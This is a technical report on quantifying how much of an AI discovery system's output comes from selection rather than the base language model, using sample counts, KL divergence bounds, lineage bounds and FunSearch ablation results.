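# Measuring selection pressure in AI discovery systems by sample counts and KL divergence

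## The best-of-n bound and three ways to count nats

In AI discovery systems, a language model writes candidate programs, often thousands or even millions of them, a scoring program runs each one, and the system keeps the best. The best-known examples are Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Searches of this kind have improved on the best known results for several problems in mathematics and computing. One way to quantify how much of such a result was already in the model and how much came from selection is to measure how far the search's output lies from what the model would have written on its own. Developers rarely publish this distance, but some report how many candidates they drew, and under certain conditions that number alone gives an upper bound on it.

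The *base sampler* is the language model with its starting prompt, before it receives any search results. The *evaluator* is the program that scores each candidate. In the simplest search, *best-of-n*, the system draws n independent candidates from one sampler and keeps the highest-scoring one. This method is cruder than FunSearch or AlphaEvolve, but we can analyse it completely.

In this hypothetical example, a model has to write a rule for packing parcels into boxes, and it only ever writes one of four programs. The evaluator gives a program one point for each box it saves. Best-of-4 then shifts the probabilities as follows (the arithmetic is original to this report).

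| Program | Score | Base sampler | Best-of-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 6.3% | 0.13 |
| B | 2 | 30% | 34.7% | 1.16 |
| C | 3 | 15% | 40.5% | 2.70 |
| D | 4 | 5% | 18.5% | 3.71 |

All four draws score 3 or less with probability 0.95^4, or 81.5%, so the search selects program D in the remaining 18.5% of runs, nearly four times its 5% chance in a single draw. The other entries come from the same kind of subtraction.

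### Nats and KL divergence

An event of probability p carries −ln p nats of information. An event with probability 1/e, about 37%, therefore carries one nat, and an event with one chance in a thousand carries about 6.9 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, the more familiar unit, which uses base-2 logarithms.

Write P(x) for the probability that the base sampler writes the output x, and Q(x) for the probability that the whole search returns it. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) of Q from P is the average log ratio of the two, where each output counts as often as the search returns it:

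D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

The KL divergence is zero if the search returns each output exactly as often as the base sampler does, and positive otherwise. For the four programs, the terms are −0.130, 0.051, 0.402 and 0.243, which add up to 0.57 nats. Swapping Q and P generally gives a different number.

*Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post by Hilton and Gao, treats this quantity as the measure of "how much optimization we have done". The quantity does not measure how much the optimization improved the output, because an evaluator that rewards the wrong thing can move the output just as many nats as a sound one. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the benefit of best-of-n depends critically on the quality of the score used for selection.

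### A ceiling for every selection rule

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, call any way of picking one of n independent draws a selection rule. The choice can depend on the draws in any way and can involve chance. Examples include taking the best of n, having a mathematician choose the most elegant of the n candidates, and using a faulty evaluator that ranks the worst one first.

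The same ceiling holds for all of them, and the proof is short. Fix an output x. The search can return x only if at least one of the n draws was x. Each draw is x with probability P(x), and the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality). Hence

Q(x) ≤ n P(x).

The ratio Q(x)/P(x) never exceeds n, so the KL divergence of the output, which is the average log ratio, is at most ln n. In the parcel example, where n is 4, the largest ratio is 3.71 and the divergence is 0.57 nats, well under the bound of ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

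Nothing in this argument concerns the evaluator, or the difficulty of the problem. It does not even use the independence of the draws. What it does need is that every draw comes from P, a condition that fails once a search feeds its results back into the prompt. The inequality also holds for whole sets of outputs: if the base sampler lands in some set with probability p, the search lands there with probability at most np. (Quantilizers, proposed systems that pick at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, rest on a similar guarantee.)

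The ceiling also follows from an explicit formula. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a procedure that picks randomly among the n draws, favouring high scores, and becomes ordinary best-of-n as a temperature parameter goes to zero. The paper's first lemma gives the probability of outputting x as P(x) times a factor. The denominator of this factor keeps the factor from exceeding n at any temperature.

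Selecting among n draws from P gives a divergence of at most ln n, but it doesn't follow that e^D draws would reproduce any search whose output lies D nats from P. If no output is more than M times as likely under the target distribution as under P, rejection sampling can imitate the target by accepting each draw with a probability proportional to this likelihood ratio and returning an accepted one. The chance of accepting none of n draws is at most e^(−n/M), so a modest multiple of M draws is enough. But KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when some rare outputs have enormous ratios. Block and Polyanskiy show that, if we know only that the target lies D nats from P, about e^(D/ε) draws suffice to come within ε of it, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the target and the distribution of the selected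 output give to any event. Their lower bounds on the number of draws nearly match. With D = 3 and ε = 0.1, e^(D/ε) is about ten trillion, while e^D is only about 20.

### The formula for best-of-n and its correction

For best-of-n itself one can do better than a ceiling, provided that no two draws ever tie. Replace each candidate by its rank u, the share of the base sampler's output that scores below it. Under the base sampler u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks falls below u only if all of them do, which has probability u^n, so the winner's rank has density n u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, ln n + (n−1) ln u, over the winner's rank. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/n, and so

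D = ln n − (n−1)/n.

The bound is 3.6 nats for n = 100, 5.9 for 1,000, and 12.8 for a million. Except when n is small, it is about ln n − 1. OpenAI estimated that reaching 10 nats requires an n of around 60,000, and named this logarithmic growth as the main limitation of best-of-n. In its experiments, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

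The nat is missing because KL divergence is an average, whereas ln n is a worst case. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure, 2024) bounds the Rényi divergences, a family of measures whose order α sets how heavily large ratios count. At α = 1, which is KL divergence, the bound is the formula above. As α grows, the bound tends to ln n, the logarithm of the largest ratio that selection among n draws can produce.

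OpenAI gave the formula as exact for distributions without point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability. A language model outputs discrete text, so each of its possible outputs is a point mass. Several later papers still used the formula as an equality for language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) disproved the equality and showed that the formula is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and an evaluator that scores 1 higher. Best-of-n then returns 1 with probability 1 − 2^(−n). As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the divergence stays below ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

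On the line of ranks, each discrete output occupies a stretch as long as its probability. The density n u^(n−1) varies along the stretch, but all its points stand for the same text, so only the total weight matters. The density can therefore be replaced by its average over the stretch, which can lower the divergence but never raises it.

Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ and all scores differ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. Any one long program has a tiny probability, so the error is then negligible. The error becomes large when n is big enough to draw the top-scoring output many times, and then grows like the logarithm of the expected number of repeats. In their tests with Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula became loose at an n of about 20 for a prompt asking for the capital of France. Another of their examples has five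 possible outputs, and the highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000. There the divergence levels off early and stays flat until n reaches about 10,000, when that output starts to appear among the samples.

Ties in the score have the same effect as repeated texts, and discovery problems can produce many ties. For example, suppose an evaluator only passes or fails candidates, and a candidate from the base sampler passes with probability 0.1. The search draws 1,000 candidates and returns one that passes, chosen without regard to its text. It almost always finds one, since the probability that all 1,000 fail is 0.9^1000, or about 10^(−46). Each passing text becomes ten times as likely as it was under the base sampler, each failing text has almost no probability, and the divergence is ln 10, about 2.3 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats. Most of the draws were unnecessary, because finding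 a pass takes ten on average. The table compares the pass/fail case with the two bounds (original arithmetic, in nats).

| Draws n | ln n | ln n − (n−1)/n | Pass/fail, success probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 2.3 |

If the evaluator broke ties by some feature of the text, for example by preferring the shortest passing program, the values in the last column would go back up, but never above those in the column to its left.

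### Sample count, rarity of success and divergence

"The number of nats" behind a discovery can therefore mean at least three things. The *sample count in nats* is ln n, where n is the number of samples the search drew. The *rarity of success* is −ln p, where p is the probability that one draw from the base sampler scores at least as well as the discovery. The *KL divergence* describes the search procedure, averaged over everything it might have returned.

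An earlier measure of rarity comes from Yudkowsky (2008), who proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* to find the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and to take the logarithm of its reciprocal, in bits. The possible outcomes can simply be counted, as with random reorderings of the letters in a book, and by such a count any working program is astronomically rare. A working program is far less rare among a language model's samples, and it becomes less rare still as models improve, because a better base sampler writes good solutions more often. One reader correctly objected under the post that the measure does not include the number of trials, which is why sample count and rarity should be kept separate. A commenter in the same thread suggested "power" for what a process achieves and "effort" for what it expends.

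The three numbers differ even in the standard case of best-of-1,000 without ties. The sample count is 6.9 nats, the divergence is 5.9, and the rarity of the winner, which varies from run to run, averages about 7.5. (The rarity of a single draw has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the largest of n such values averages 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58.) In the pass/fail case above, the sample count is still 6.9, but rarity and divergence are both 2.3.

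Luck can widen the gap between rarity and divergence much further. Suppose ten draws turn up a solution that the base sampler writes once in a million attempts. Its rarity is 13.8 nats, while the divergence of a ten-draw search cannot exceed 2.3 nats. Both figures can be right because the divergence averages over all runs, and such a search finds a solution that good at most once in 100,000 runs. We therefore cannot infer the divergence from a single impressive result.

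When a search stops at its first success, rarity and divergence are equal. Beirami and colleagues prove that drawing until a candidate reaches a fixed threshold gives a divergence of exactly ln(1/p), where p is the chance that one draw reaches it. Their estimator of this divergence needs only M, the number of the successful draw, and equals 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(M−1). A success on the tenth draw gives an estimate of 2.8 nats, and one on the thousandth gives 7.5. The estimator is correct on average, but an estimate from a single run is very noisy, and a success on the first draw gives zero whatever the true value.

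### Why string surprisal is a different matter

The *string surprisal* of a winning program is minus the log of the probability that the base sampler writes that exact text. It is easy to compute for open models, because language models assign a probability to every text, but it does not measure selection pressure.

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024) gives an example in which CodeLlama, a code-writing model from Meta, assigns probability 0.20 to a tab character as the first token and then 0.31 to "return". Even these ordinary tokens have surprisals of 1.6 and 1.2 nats. Papers on code usually report the average instead of the sum. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) defines perplexity as exp(H), where H is the average surprisal per token in nats,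 so the surprisal of an N-token text is N times the natural logarithm of its perplexity. If we assume a perplexity of 1.65 for illustration, the average is about half a nat per token, and an ordinary 200-token program totals about 100 nats.

No search took place in that example. One draw from the base sampler measures zero nats by both KL divergence and sample count, yet its text may carry 100 nats of surprisal. In the simplest version of the puzzle, from Yudkowsky's post, somebody flips a coin 30 times. Every possible sequence carries 20.8 nats, so that figure is not evidence that anyone was aiming at the sequence that comes up. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) states an equipartition property for language models, which says that over a long text generated by a model, the average surprisal per token approaches the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew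 the tokens. Typical long outputs therefore have high total surprisal, which grows with length.

The evaluator also accepts many different texts, because a program that solves a problem still solves it with other variable names, other comments or a harmless reordering of its lines. Each variant adds to the probability of success, so string surprisal is an upper limit on how rare success is, and usually a very loose one. A search that depended on one exact text with a surprisal of 100 nats would need about e^100 draws, more than 10^43, to find it reliably.

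### Working from published figures

Papers on discovery systems rarely report p or Q, but they may report how many attempts were made and how many succeeded. A few inequalities convert those counts into bounds in nats.

If N independent draws from the base sampler contain no success, its success probability p may still be positive. The probability of N failures in a row is (1−p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so we can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial. At the same confidence, the rarity of success, −ln p, is at least ln N − 1.1 nats. A thousand failures put it above 5.8 nats but set no upper limit, because the base sampler might be unable to succeed at all.

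Unpublished failures call for a correction in the other direction. Suppose that only a fraction s of runs on a problem succeeds, and that the developers publish only the successes. Readers then see the output distribution conditional on success. Conditioning on an event of probability s multiplies no probability by more than 1/s, so a published output x has probability at most nP(x)/s, and the bound becomes

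D ≤ ln n + ln(1/s).

If a system is run twenty times with 1,000 draws per run, and only one run succeeds and is published, the ceiling is ln 20,000 = ln 1,000 + ln 20 = 6.9 + 3.0 = 9.9 nats. Readers may use 6.9 nats instead if the paper describes only the successful run.

Ceilings alone cannot show that a search did much. For a lower bound one needs the *data-processing inequality*, which states that discarding detail never increases KL divergence. Discard everything about an output except whether it succeeds. If the search succeeds with probability q and one draw from the base sampler with probability p, then

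D(Q‖P) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln( (1−q)/(1−p) ).

As q approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches ln(1/p), the rarity of success. If a search succeeds in 90% of runs on a problem where the base sampler succeeds once in 10,000 draws, the right-hand side is 8.0 nats. Best-of-n would need about 23,000 draws to reach the same success rate, which gives an upper bound of 10.0 nats, so the two inequalities place the divergence between 8.0 and 10.0 nats.

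If N draws from the base sampler all fail, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/N on its success rate p. For a fixed q above p, the lower bound falls as p rises, so it stays valid when this limit replaces p. For example, if 1,000 base draws all fail and the search succeeds 90% of the time, the KL divergence of the search's output from the base sampler is at least 4.9 nats, with 95% confidence. The search's success rate q has to be estimated from repeated runs, because a single published success barely constrains it, and the uncertainty in that estimate adds to the uncertainty in the bound.

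## Why the bound changes when results are fed back into the search

The ceiling of ln n nats holds only if every draw comes from the base sampler. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve break this condition by design, because they copy high-scoring programs into later prompts for the model to build on. The output of such a search can lie much further than ln n from the base sampler, as a toy problem shows. (Calculations and bounds below without a named source are original to this report.)

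In the toy problem, the target is a string of 100 ones, and the evaluator counts the ones in each candidate. The base sampler sets each position to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it produces the target with probability 2^(−100), and the rarity of success is 100 ln 2, or 69.3 nats. Best-of-n would need around 10^30 draws to find the target, and the best of 450 draws typically has only about 65 ones.

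*Randomized local search* does far better. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) defines it as starting from a random string, flipping one random position at a time, and keeping the new string if it scores at least as high as the old one. If 50 of 100 positions are wrong, half of all flips improve the string, so the first improvement takes two flips on average. With k wrong positions left, the next improvement takes an average of 100/k flips. The total is 100 × (1/50 + 1/49 + ... + 1), or about 450 flips, including 100 to fix the last wrong position. *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (Doerr and Doerr, 2013) proves a very precise formula for a random starting string, which gives about 449 flips for a length of 100.

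A sample count of 450 therefore corresponds to ln 450, or 6.1 nats. But a search that runs until it succeeds always returns the target, so its divergence from the base sampler is the full 69.3 nats. With a fixed budget of 1,000 evaluations, the search finds the target in about 99.8% of runs, so by the data-processing inequality the divergence is still at least 69 nats, ten times ln 1,000. So ln n does not bound the divergence from the base sampler once a search uses its own results.

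### The averaged proposal distribution

Part of the original proof survives. Suppose a search draws n candidates and returns one of them, and the distribution behind each draw may depend on everything that happened before. Boole's inequality still caps Q(x) at the sum of the n probabilities that each draw is x. Write P̄(x) for the average of these n probabilities, over the draws in a run and over all the ways a run could go. Then

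Q(x) ≤ n P̄(x).

P̄ is the averaged proposal distribution, and the KL divergence of the output from it is at most ln n. This holds whether the search changes its prompts, its model's weights or both. It doesn't involve the base sampler P at all, which enters only when we split the log ratio in two:

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P̄) + Σ Q(x) ln( P̄(x)/P(x) ).

The sum on the right measures how much more likely the search's outputs are under its averaged proposals, P̄, than under the base sampler, P. It is an average over Q, so it is not a KL divergence between P̄ and P. In best-of-n, P̄ equals P, so the sum is zero.

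In the toy problem with 1,000 evaluations, nearly every run proposes the target exactly once, because every later flip leads away from it. The target's probability under P̄ is therefore about 1/1,000. Its rarity is 69.3 nats under the base sampler and 6.9 under P̄, so the sample count accounts for about a tenth of the total and the sum contributes the other 62.4 nats.

A published sample count is not enough to calculate that sum. With an open model, one could compute the winning program's probability under every prompt in the search log and compare the average with its probability under the starting prompt. But a single log would exaggerate the result, because P̄ averages over all runs, and the winning run's prompts contained the winner's own parents, which most other runs would never produce.

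### The lineage bound

A different reference distribution gives a bound that we can calculate from the structure of the search. Consider the simplest evolutionary search, in which each generation draws b independent children of the current program and the best child becomes the next parent. Write M(y|x) for the probability that the model writes y when its prompt contains x. In the neutral lineage, each generation draws one child and always accepts it, so the chain from the starting program x₀ to the program x_T has probability

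M(x₁|x₀) × M(x₂|x₁) × ... × M(x_T|x_(T−1)).

Under selection, the probability of the same chain is a product of T best-of-b probabilities. The log of the ratio between the two products is a sum of T terms, one for each generation. On average, each term is the divergence of best-of-b from a single sampler, M(·|x) for the current parent x, and the best-of-n formula caps that at ln b − (b−1)/b. This decomposition is the *chain rule* for KL divergence. Discarding every program except the last cannot increase the divergence, so the final program satisfies

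D(final program‖neutral final program) ≤ T ( ln b − (b−1)/b ).

The table divides 1,000 evaluations into generations in different ways. The sample count is 6.9 nats in every row.

| Generations T | Children b | Lineage bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 36.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 140.3 |
| 200 | 5 | 161.9 |
| 500 | 2 | 96.6 |

Five children per generation gives the highest upper bound per evaluation, about 0.16 nats. These figures are upper bounds on how far selection can move the lineage, and a real search may move it much less. If the model keeps writing the same few children, or if many children tie in score, most of the selection has no effect.

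The local search in the toy problem also keeps the parent if its child is worse. The natural neutral comparison is then a chain that picks at random among the parent and its b children. Selection multiplies the probability of each choice by at most b + 1, so the bound becomes T ln(b+1). With one starting string and 999 flips, it is 999 ln 2, or 692 nats, ten times the actual distance. In this example, the neutral lineage has the same distribution as the base sampler, because a string that starts uniformly random stays so when a coin decides whether to keep each flip. We have no reason to expect this when a language model repeatedly rewrites programs.

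### Archives, second parents and batches of children

Most program-search systems keep an archive and may pick any earlier program as a parent, so they have no fixed number of children per generation. The divergence can still be bounded if each prompt contains only one parent. For any T of the n candidates, taken in order of creation, the probability that they form a particular chain of texts is at most the neutral probability of that chain, whatever rule the search uses to pick parents. The number of ways to choose the T candidates is the binomial coefficient C(n,T), so the divergence from a neutral lineage of the same length is at most ln C(n,T). For 1,000 candidates and a lineage of ten steps, this is 53.9 nats, compared with 36.2 for ten separate generations of 100. If the length could take any of L values, the bound increases by up to ln L.

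Prompts with two parents weaken the bound further. If we trace only one parent at each step, we treat the other as fixed text and leave out the selection that produced it and its ancestors. To include that selection, we must replace T with the number of distinct programs in the whole family tree, which can double with each generation back until the archive size limits it. With 1,000 candidates, the bound can then reach about 690 nats, which is too high to be informative. The neutral reference also changes, to a family tree of the same shape produced without selection.

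*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks the model for up to seven distinct programs in a single response, and it explicitly does not assume that these are independent. The ceiling of ln b per generation holds without independence, provided that M stands for the average distribution of the b programs in a response, but the deduction of (b−1)/b requires it. If the model spread its b programs perfectly, so that exactly one always fell in the top 1/b of its usual output, keeping the best would give the full ln b. Without the deduction, the ceiling for seven programs rises from 1.09 to 1.95 nats per generation.

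TurboEvolve can also start from a pool of programs that earlier runs produced. The new run's sample count doesn't include the selection in those runs, and neither does a lineage that begins with the pool. We would have to count selection in both the earlier runs and the new one to measure divergence from the original base sampler.

### Why surviving fractions do not multiply into a base probability

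Suppose that a tenth of the children survive in each of twelve generations. Each fraction refers to a different population, because the children in every generation descend from parents that the search has already selected. We therefore cannot multiply the fractions to conclude that success has a probability of 10^(−12), or a rarity of 27.6 nats, under the base sampler.

The toy problem lets us check this against a known answer, since the base sampler writes the target with probability e^(−69.3). If the search starts with 50 wrong positions, the chance that a flip is an improvement is 50/100, then 49/100, and so on down to 1/100. The product of these 50 fractions is e^(−81.8), which is too small by a factor of about 260,000. With a different mutation operator, the product can be far too large. If 90% of flips landed on a wrong position, it would be 0.9^50, or e^(−5.3), but the base sampler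 would still write the target only about once in 10^30 draws.

There is a method in which the fractions do multiply correctly. Statisticians use *multilevel splitting* to estimate the probabilities of very rare events, and its origins lie in work on particle physics by Kahn and Harris in the 1950s. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, note that its basic form can be read as a genetic algorithm with mutation and selection. It sets a series of rising score levels and writes the probability of passing the last one as a product:

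P(S > L_m) = P(S > L₀) × P(S > L₁ | S > L₀) × ... × P(S > L_m | S > L_(m−1)).

The algorithm first draws a sample from the base distribution and records the share that passes the first level. It discards the rest and copies survivors at random to restore the sample's size. Then it moves each copy by a random step and cancels any step that would take it back below the level. The share that passes the next level is an estimate of the next factor in the product.

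Those random steps must be *reversible* with respect to the base distribution, meaning that if candidates follow that distribution, steps from x to y are as frequent as steps from y to x. The sample then continues to represent the base distribution above the current level, no matter how often the algorithm copies and moves its members.

In the toy problem, flipping a random position is reversible because all strings are equally likely. Local search breaks this reversibility by rejecting every step that lowers the score, whereas splitting rejects only steps that fall below the current level. As a result, local search improves a string with exactly 50 ones in only 50% of attempts, even though 85% of all strings with at least 50 ones have at least 51.

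*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes the product as an unbiased estimate, meaning it is correct on average, when the levels are fixed in advance. Good levels are hard to guess, so adaptive versions set them during the run, for example so that three quarters of the sample passes each time. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) that an adaptive estimate is also unbiased if the replacements come from the exact conditional distribution. For the practical version with random steps, Cérou and Guyader proved that the estimate converges to the right value and, for large samples, is as precise as one with optimally placed levels. Simple sampling would need at least about 1/p draws to estimate a probability p with reasonable precision.

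A language model's rewrites would be reversible only if P(x)M(y|x) equalled P(y)M(x|y) for every pair of programs x and y. A prompt that asks for improvements is not designed to meet this condition. With access to the model's token probabilities, one could enforce it using the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which rejects some steps at random so that moves from x to y are as frequent as moves from y to x. The surviving fractions could then be used to estimate how rare success is. The search would probably be slow, because the rule rejects many of the steps towards programs that the base sampler rarely writes.

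### Evaluator feedback as information

We can also bound the divergence by counting the evaluator's answers. Suppose the search receives k yes-or-no answers, such as whether each new string beats the old one. If fair coin tosses replaced the evaluator, they would match its answers with probability 2^(−k), and the search would then proceed as it would have with the evaluator. Any output is therefore at most 2^k times as likely with real answers as with random ones, so the KL divergence of the real search from the random one is at most k ln 2, or one bit (0.69 nats) per answer.

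Control theory has a similar limit. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, considered a controller that observes a system in a random state X and then chooses an action C. *Entropy*, the average of −ln p over the possible states, measures the uncertainty about the system. They showed that the entropy that the controller removes satisfies

ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(without observation) + I(X;C).

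The *mutual information* I(X;C) measures how much the action depends on the state. In their example, the system is a single random bit, which the controller can leave alone or flip. A controller that cannot see the bit cannot reduce its entropy, but one that sees it can always set it to zero, removing one bit of entropy with one bit of information.

The toy problem is this example repeated at 100 positions. The whole run can be treated as one action, which is flipping a chosen set of positions. It reduces the string's entropy from 69.3 nats to zero, and this reduction equals the KL divergence because the base sampler is uniform. Flipping a fixed set of positions only rearranges the strings and cannot reduce entropy, so the chosen set must carry all 69.3 nats, or 100 bits, of information about the starting string. A search that learns one bit per comparison therefore needs at least 100 comparisons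 to succeed every time. Testing the positions in order takes exactly 100. The random version needs about 450 because most of its flips retest a position.

Touchette and Lloyd's later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines the term for control without observation as the largest entropy reduction that any fixed action achieves from any initial distribution. The definition covers every initial distribution because an observation narrows the possible states, and a fixed action may remove more entropy from the narrowed distribution than from the original one. The bound therefore holds, but it is sometimes uninformative, because a system with one action that destroys all variation has a large term whether or not anybody uses that action.

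The theorem also covers only a single round of observation and action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes. An evolutionary search has many rounds, and summing the mutual information from each round does not give a general upper bound. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the known multi-step version very weak. That version guarantees only that some strategy stays within the sum. Other strategies may exceed it because the sum omits correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. The coin-toss argument avoids this problem by counting all the answers in the run together.

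An observed bit can add more than one bit of optimization, depending on how we measure optimization. Suppose a controller chooses a million-bit message and tries to send it through a channel that opens only for the correct 50-bit password. We can measure the controller's influence by how much the outcome reveals about the message it chose. If the controller has to guess the password, its influence is about a billionth of a bit. If it observes the 50-bit password first, its influence is a million bits.

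The coin-toss bound is consistent with this. For any one message, seeing the password raises the probability of delivery from 2^(−50) to 1, a gain of exactly 50 bits. The million bits come from the number of different messages the controller could have sent.

Program search can resemble the lock. A short piece of feedback in a prompt may lead a model to switch to another algorithm and rewrite hundreds of tokens. The new program is only a little more likely than it would be in the same search under random feedback, because random feedback would sometimes have included the same piece. But relative to the base sampler, whose prompt contains no feedback, the change in probability is limited only by how strongly the model can respond to the prompt.

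### Language-model mutation without selection

The lineage bound measures distance from the neutral lineage, so it depends on what a language model does when it repeatedly rewrites a program without selection. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested this in *Mutation Without Variation*. Their programs steer an agent around a grid and are written in a small language with conditions, loops, sensor queries and four actions. At each step the model received the current program and returned a changed version. The system accepted every valid program and asked the model again when one was invalid. Each chain lasted 300 accepted mutations.

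Each chain was measured by the number of distinct programs it visited and the number of distinct *skeletons*, which keep a program's control structure but ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right. In the first experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ran 150 chains, using 50 differently worded instructions on each of three starting programs. The median chain visited only about 10 skeletons, and 71% of chains visited fewer than 100 distinct programs. By comparison, a classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain, so the small size of the language does not explain the model's low counts.

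Many of the model's chains ended up in short loops. In one chain the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs.

The wording of the instruction greatly affected the number of programs and skeletons produced, in ways that were hard to predict. Four of the instructions were run 30 times each. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons, about as many as random mutation, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 52 programs and only 1.7 skeletons. Results also varied across seven models or settings, from as few as 6 programs and one skeleton for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 301 programs and 225 skeletons for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning. The differences between models are less certain because each combination of model and instruction had only one chain.

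A neutral lineage can thus end far from the base sampler, even though the lineage bound is zero when each generation has one child. Suppose that repeated rewriting almost always ends in a skeleton that the base sampler writes once in a thousand attempts. The final program is then about 6.9 nats from the base sampler, even though no evaluator selected any programs. Convergence also loosens the lineage bound when there is selection, because the best-of-n formula overestimates the divergence if a parent has only a few likely children.

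Biologists have argued about the same choice of reference. Tkačik and colleagues measure the information that natural selection creates as the KL divergence of a population's distribution of genotypes under selection from the distribution it would have without selection. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that this gives mutation too large a role, since mutation shapes the distribution without selection even when it has almost no effect on how evolution proceeds.

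That objection is weaker for program search, where the mutation operator writes every candidate. But rewording the operator's instruction changes the neutral lineage, and therefore how far the same winning program lies from it. A figure from the lineage bound therefore applies only to a particular model and prompt.

Measuring a neutral lineage directly would take many chains, because the 300 programs in one chain are not independent observations. If none of 30 independent chains ended with a winning skeleton, its neutral probability would be below 10% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. That establishes a rarity of only at least 2.3 nats. Establishing at least 10 nats this way would take about 66,000 chains.

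Gurkan and colleagues also note that they studied a single small language and looked only at the form of programs, so programs with the same skeleton may still behave differently. They leave open how selection interacts with the model's tendency to converge, but suggest that selection may help push a model out of the regions where it would otherwise settle.

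## FunSearch: two million programs and an admissible set

FunSearch writes programs that build mathematical objects. Its distance from the base sampler is easier to estimate than most, because its developers also ran the base sampler on its own. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced the system in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of their targets was an admissible set, an object that mathematicians use to construct large cap sets. (The figures in nats below are original calculations from published counts.)

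### Cap sets and admissible sets

A *cap set* is a collection of vectors, here strings of 0s, 1s and 2s, in which no three different vectors add up to zero. Addition works position by position and modulo 3, so a total of 3 or 6 counts as zero. With two positions, the vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Including 22 would break it, because 00, 11 and 22 sum to zero. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only for vectors of up to six positions, or dimensions.

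Mathematicians also want to know how fast the size of the largest cap set grows with the dimension. Before FunSearch, they had proved that each extra dimension multiplies it, in the long run, by a factor between 2.2180 and 2.756. *Admissible sets* can raise the lower bound, because each one describes how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. Every vector in an admissible set has n positions and exactly w non-zero entries, and no two vectors have the same set of non-zero positions. Any three vectors must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order.

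An admissible set can hold at most one vector for each way of choosing w places out of n. A set that reaches this limit is called full-sized and written I(n,w). The set I(15,10) has 3,003 vectors and raises the lower bound on the growth factor to 2.2194.

### The search procedure

The developers write most of each program. This fixed part, the *skeleton*, starts with an empty set and scores every possible vector with a *priority function*. It then adds vectors in order of priority, skipping any that would break the rules. The language model writes only the priority function, which initially returns zero for every vector.

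The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick two earlier priority functions, favouring those with high scores.
2. Put them into a prompt in order of score, as versions 0 and 1, followed by the header of an empty version 2.
3. Have the model complete the empty function, four times per prompt.
4. Run the skeleton with each new function, score it by the size of the set it builds, and store it unless it crashed or ran out of time.

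FunSearch used Codey, a Google model for writing code, without further training on these problems. To keep the programs diverse, FunSearch divides them among ten *islands*, and both programs in a prompt come from the same island. Within an island, it groups programs with identical scores and tends to pick high-scoring groups and, within a group, shorter programs. Every four hours, it clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

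The lineage bound is far too loose to be useful here because each prompt contains two parents and there are millions of candidates. The estimates have to come from the sample count and control experiments.

### Five runs of the base sampler

In the supplement to their paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed or replaced parts of FunSearch and ran each version five times on I(15,10).

| Version | Runs that found the full-sized set |
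|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program per prompt | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| Starting prompt only | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, in place of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutations in place of a language model | 0 of 5 |

The version with only the starting prompt is ordinary best-of-n from the base sampler.

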